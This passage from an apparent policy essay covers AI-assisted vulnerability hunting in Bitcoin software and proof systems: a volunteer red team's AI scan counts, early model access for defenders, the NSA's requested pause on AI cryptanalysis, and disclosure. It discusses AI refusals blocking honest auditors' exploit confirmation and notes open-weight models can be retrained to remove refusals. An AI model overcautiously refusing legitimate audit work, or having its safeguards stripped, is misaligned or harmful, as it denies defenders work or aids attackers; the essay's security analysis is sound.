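No public report confirms that AI helped anyone exploit a proof system, and it is still unknown whether the attackers who targeted Aztec and Liquid used it. Thieves have little reason to disclose their tools, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that attackers are not using AI this way.

Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Red Team Finds 85 Critical Flaws Across 390 Open Source Repos*, which covers other Bitcoin software, mentions that the exchange Boltz paused its operations to catch up with AI-driven hacking attempts. It does not explain how Boltz knew that AI was involved, and it describes no theft.

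AI review failed to prevent a much larger loss. By early August 2026, thieves had stolen more than $100 million in bitcoin through a flaw in how Coldcard, a hardware wallet, generated random numbers. According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), the manufacturer, Coinkite, had reviewed the wallet's software with AI tools, which missed the flaw. The OECD lists the theft as an AI incident because of the failed review, not because of any use of AI by the thieves.

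The Coldcard flaw was in the interaction between software components. Coldcard is not a proof system, but zkVMs also have many components that depend on one another. A project that treats a clean AI review as proof of safety could make the same mistake.

### What the Bitcoin red team counted

After the Coldcard theft, volunteers formed the Bitcoin Red Team to search Bitcoin's open-source software for flaws using AI. A software engineer known as Calle leads it with Rob Hamilton, who runs an insurance company for people who hold their own bitcoin. The team's figures count findings, most of which have not been publicly confirmed.

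The first set of figures below comes from an update that Bitcoin Magazine quotes. The second comes from the team itself, in *Bitcoin Red Team Update*, a post by calle.

| | After 27.5 hours | After 108 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Projects scanned | 390 | 501 |
| Findings | 4,962 | 7,958 |
| Rated critical | 85 | – |
| Rated high or critical | 720 | 1,280 |
| With a reproducible proof of concept | – | 24.7%, or about 1,970 |

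The 1,280 findings combine two severity levels, and the team assigned the ratings itself, so it would be a mistake to call them critical exploits. The 24.7% covers findings of every severity, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 1,280 have a working test. There is also no public total of how many the projects' maintainers have confirmed.

The team saw the rising shares of severe findings and of proofs of concept as signs of better accuracy. The share of severe findings is poor evidence, because a model that exaggerates more would also rate more findings as severe. Proofs of concept are better evidence, but only if they reproduce something an attacker could really do, and some of those from the OpenVM scans did not.

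After 27 hours, the team was reporting 2.31 high or critical findings per person per hour, or one every 26 minutes, which leaves little time to check each one by hand. Unchained's *Volunteer red team says AI audit turned up 85 critical bugs* reports that Calle apologised to overwhelmed maintainers and said the team was still learning to separate real findings from noise. He defended the speed by saying that others could find the same bugs.

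Calle's reasoning is sound if the findings are real, because searching has become cheap. The team spent a little over $40,000 on AI use for 390 repositories, or about $100 each. A thief could easily afford that. But large numbers of weak reports can delay fixes for the serious bugs among them. Hamilton said the bottleneck was coordination, not discovery.

He also noticed that engineers who knew a subject well could get valuable results from the harness when the model detected only that something was wrong. This favours defenders, who usually know their own code best. But most of the software was not for proof systems, so the team's results are weak evidence of how many soundness bugs remain.

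### Early access for defenders

A company can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Defense One, 2026).

Deciding who gets access is difficult. The Bitcoin Red Team alone scanned 501 projects, more than three times the number of organisations in Glasswing. One organisation can protect many projects, as Cloudflare does when it repairs a library that others use. But a small team that runs an immutable contract may have nobody to search for flaws on its behalf, even if the contract holds millions of dollars.

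Access can also end unexpectedly. Defense One describes an account, attributed to an official, that the NSA's red teams (staff who test defences by attacking them) could no longer use Mythos because their authority to use it had come through Glasswing.

The Orchard discovery suggests that early access to a model has limits as a defense. If Anthropic had given Zcash's developers Opus 4.8 a month before releasing it, they might have finished the repair before anyone else could run the same search, but only if someone had thought to aim the model at the right circuit.

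### What refusals cost honest auditors

Companies can also train models to refuse requests for help with attacks, or block those requests with separate software. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography. The NSA is considering limits on what commercial users can do, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on two unnamed people.

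Refusals are harder to apply to audits of proof systems than to obvious requests for malware, because auditors and attackers both begin by asking whether a circuit is missing a constraint. To confirm that one is missing, the auditor then needs a false proof that the real verifier accepts. If a model had refused this step, Hornby and Axiom would have had to check their suspicions by hand.

The Red Team at first had limited access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it relied heavily on Chinese models that anyone could download. As the team became better known, OpenAI gave it access to GPT Sol. Bitcoin Magazine does not say whether safeguards, usage limits or something else had limited the team's access.

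One possible compromise is to verify users, so that a company could allow known auditors to test exploits on private networks while refusing the same requests from strangers. This would have helped Hornby, who had worked on Zcash for years, but a capable newcomer could still have trouble getting access. A company could also refuse only attacks on standard algorithms and allow code audits. The joint statement's reference to "widely used cryptography" might permit that, though it is unclear whether a proof system that depends on a common curve would count as widely used.

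### How long a head start lasts

Any restriction on access loses much of its value once attackers have an equally good open-weight model. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model and run it privately, so its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. Users can also retrain it to remove refusals.

A person quoted by Geo News cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. The Chinese models the Red Team used were open-weight, so this lag gives a rough idea of how long restrictions might help. The estimates describe general ability, and skill at finding soundness bugs could lag by more or less. If they compare public models, the gap to unreleased American models is larger.

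Ninety days would be plenty of time for a repair like Orchard's. For the CIRCL flaw that took 66 days to patch, it would leave 24 days to find the bug. Ninety days is too short for most of the changes that a weakness in the underlying mathematics would require. Anthropic and OpenAI have known about the weaknesses for some time, and even they don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

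Still, a short head start can help defenders a lot if they use it to search. In the earlier example, three months of exclusive access to the fastest search gave them a 95% chance of finding the flaw. An attacker who got the same ability later could exploit the flaw only if the defenders had missed it or had not finished repairing it. If the contract were immutable, the extra months would mainly give defenders time to move money out.

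### Withholding the methods

It is normal to keep a flaw secret until the repair is ready, and for Orchard the secrecy lasted only a few days. Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date for publishing the methods behind their cryptographic findings, and some of the affected systems may take years to replace.

In the meantime, some people must act with much less information than others. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had received a briefing and could not share all the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. That would include many proof systems and the curves in Zcash's new Ironwood pool. The nine Bitcoin developers who planned post-quantum signatures had no such briefing.

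The companies could reveal how serious a weakness is without explaining the method. For example, they could name the affected system and publish an estimate of its remaining security in bits, or solve a public challenge that was previously too hard to solve. Developers would then know how quickly to respond. Attackers would also learn which problem was worth studying, so disclosure would be most useful for systems whose users can still switch or withdraw.

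### The NSA's request to pause

The US government has considered going further and stopping some of the research. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and another federal agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

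VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied, but sources quoted by Geo News say all three did. According to those sources, Google's research nearly stopped in November and Anthropic's has been on hold since October. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause.

The NSA has also proposed rules that could last much longer. It is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest US controls on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict many encryption programs.

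The case for a pause is strongest where a discovery would threaten systems that nobody can replace quickly. Spies cannot steal an attack that no one has developed, and a delay gives organisations more time to change their encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the government is right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees the results.

Goldwasser (2026), who helped to define zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, opposes slowing the research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published on 4 December, argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it. She supports coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure while engineers prepare repairs. But she opposes slowing discovery itself because, she argues, nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories.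 She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement the next day. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, stated the objection to the NSA's plan more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

HAWK is a good example for Goldwasser's side because nobody had deployed it when the weakness was found. A pause that year could have delayed the discovery until after HAWK was in use, when replacing it would have been much harder. The companies' latest findings are a less clear example because they affect systems already in use. However, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third group could too.

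The pause may also use up the lead it is supposed to protect. One of the sources said it had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If Chinese laboratories are 90 days behind and have continued the same work, the remaining lead would be about one month. This estimate would be wrong if the Chinese laboratories depend on results from American ones, as the intelligence officials fear. In that case, protecting the results better would address the danger more directly than a pause, provided companies can keep a determined government out.

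The proposed rules would also limit who can do the research. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified them. Findings about proof systems would also become harder to judge, because few people understand a particular curve or hash function well enough to do so, and they live in many countries.

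Experts disagree on how many serious weaknesses AI is likely to find. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, describes the cryptographer Matthew Green as rather worried that AI could vastly outperform people at breaking ciphers. Schneier is more optimistic because cryptographers tend to build in large safety margins. If Schneier is right, most discoveries will reduce those margins without making an attack practical, and researchers can publish them at little risk. If Green is right, a stolen result could do far more harm, but a rival with a similar model would also be more likely to find it independently, and a pause would gain less time.
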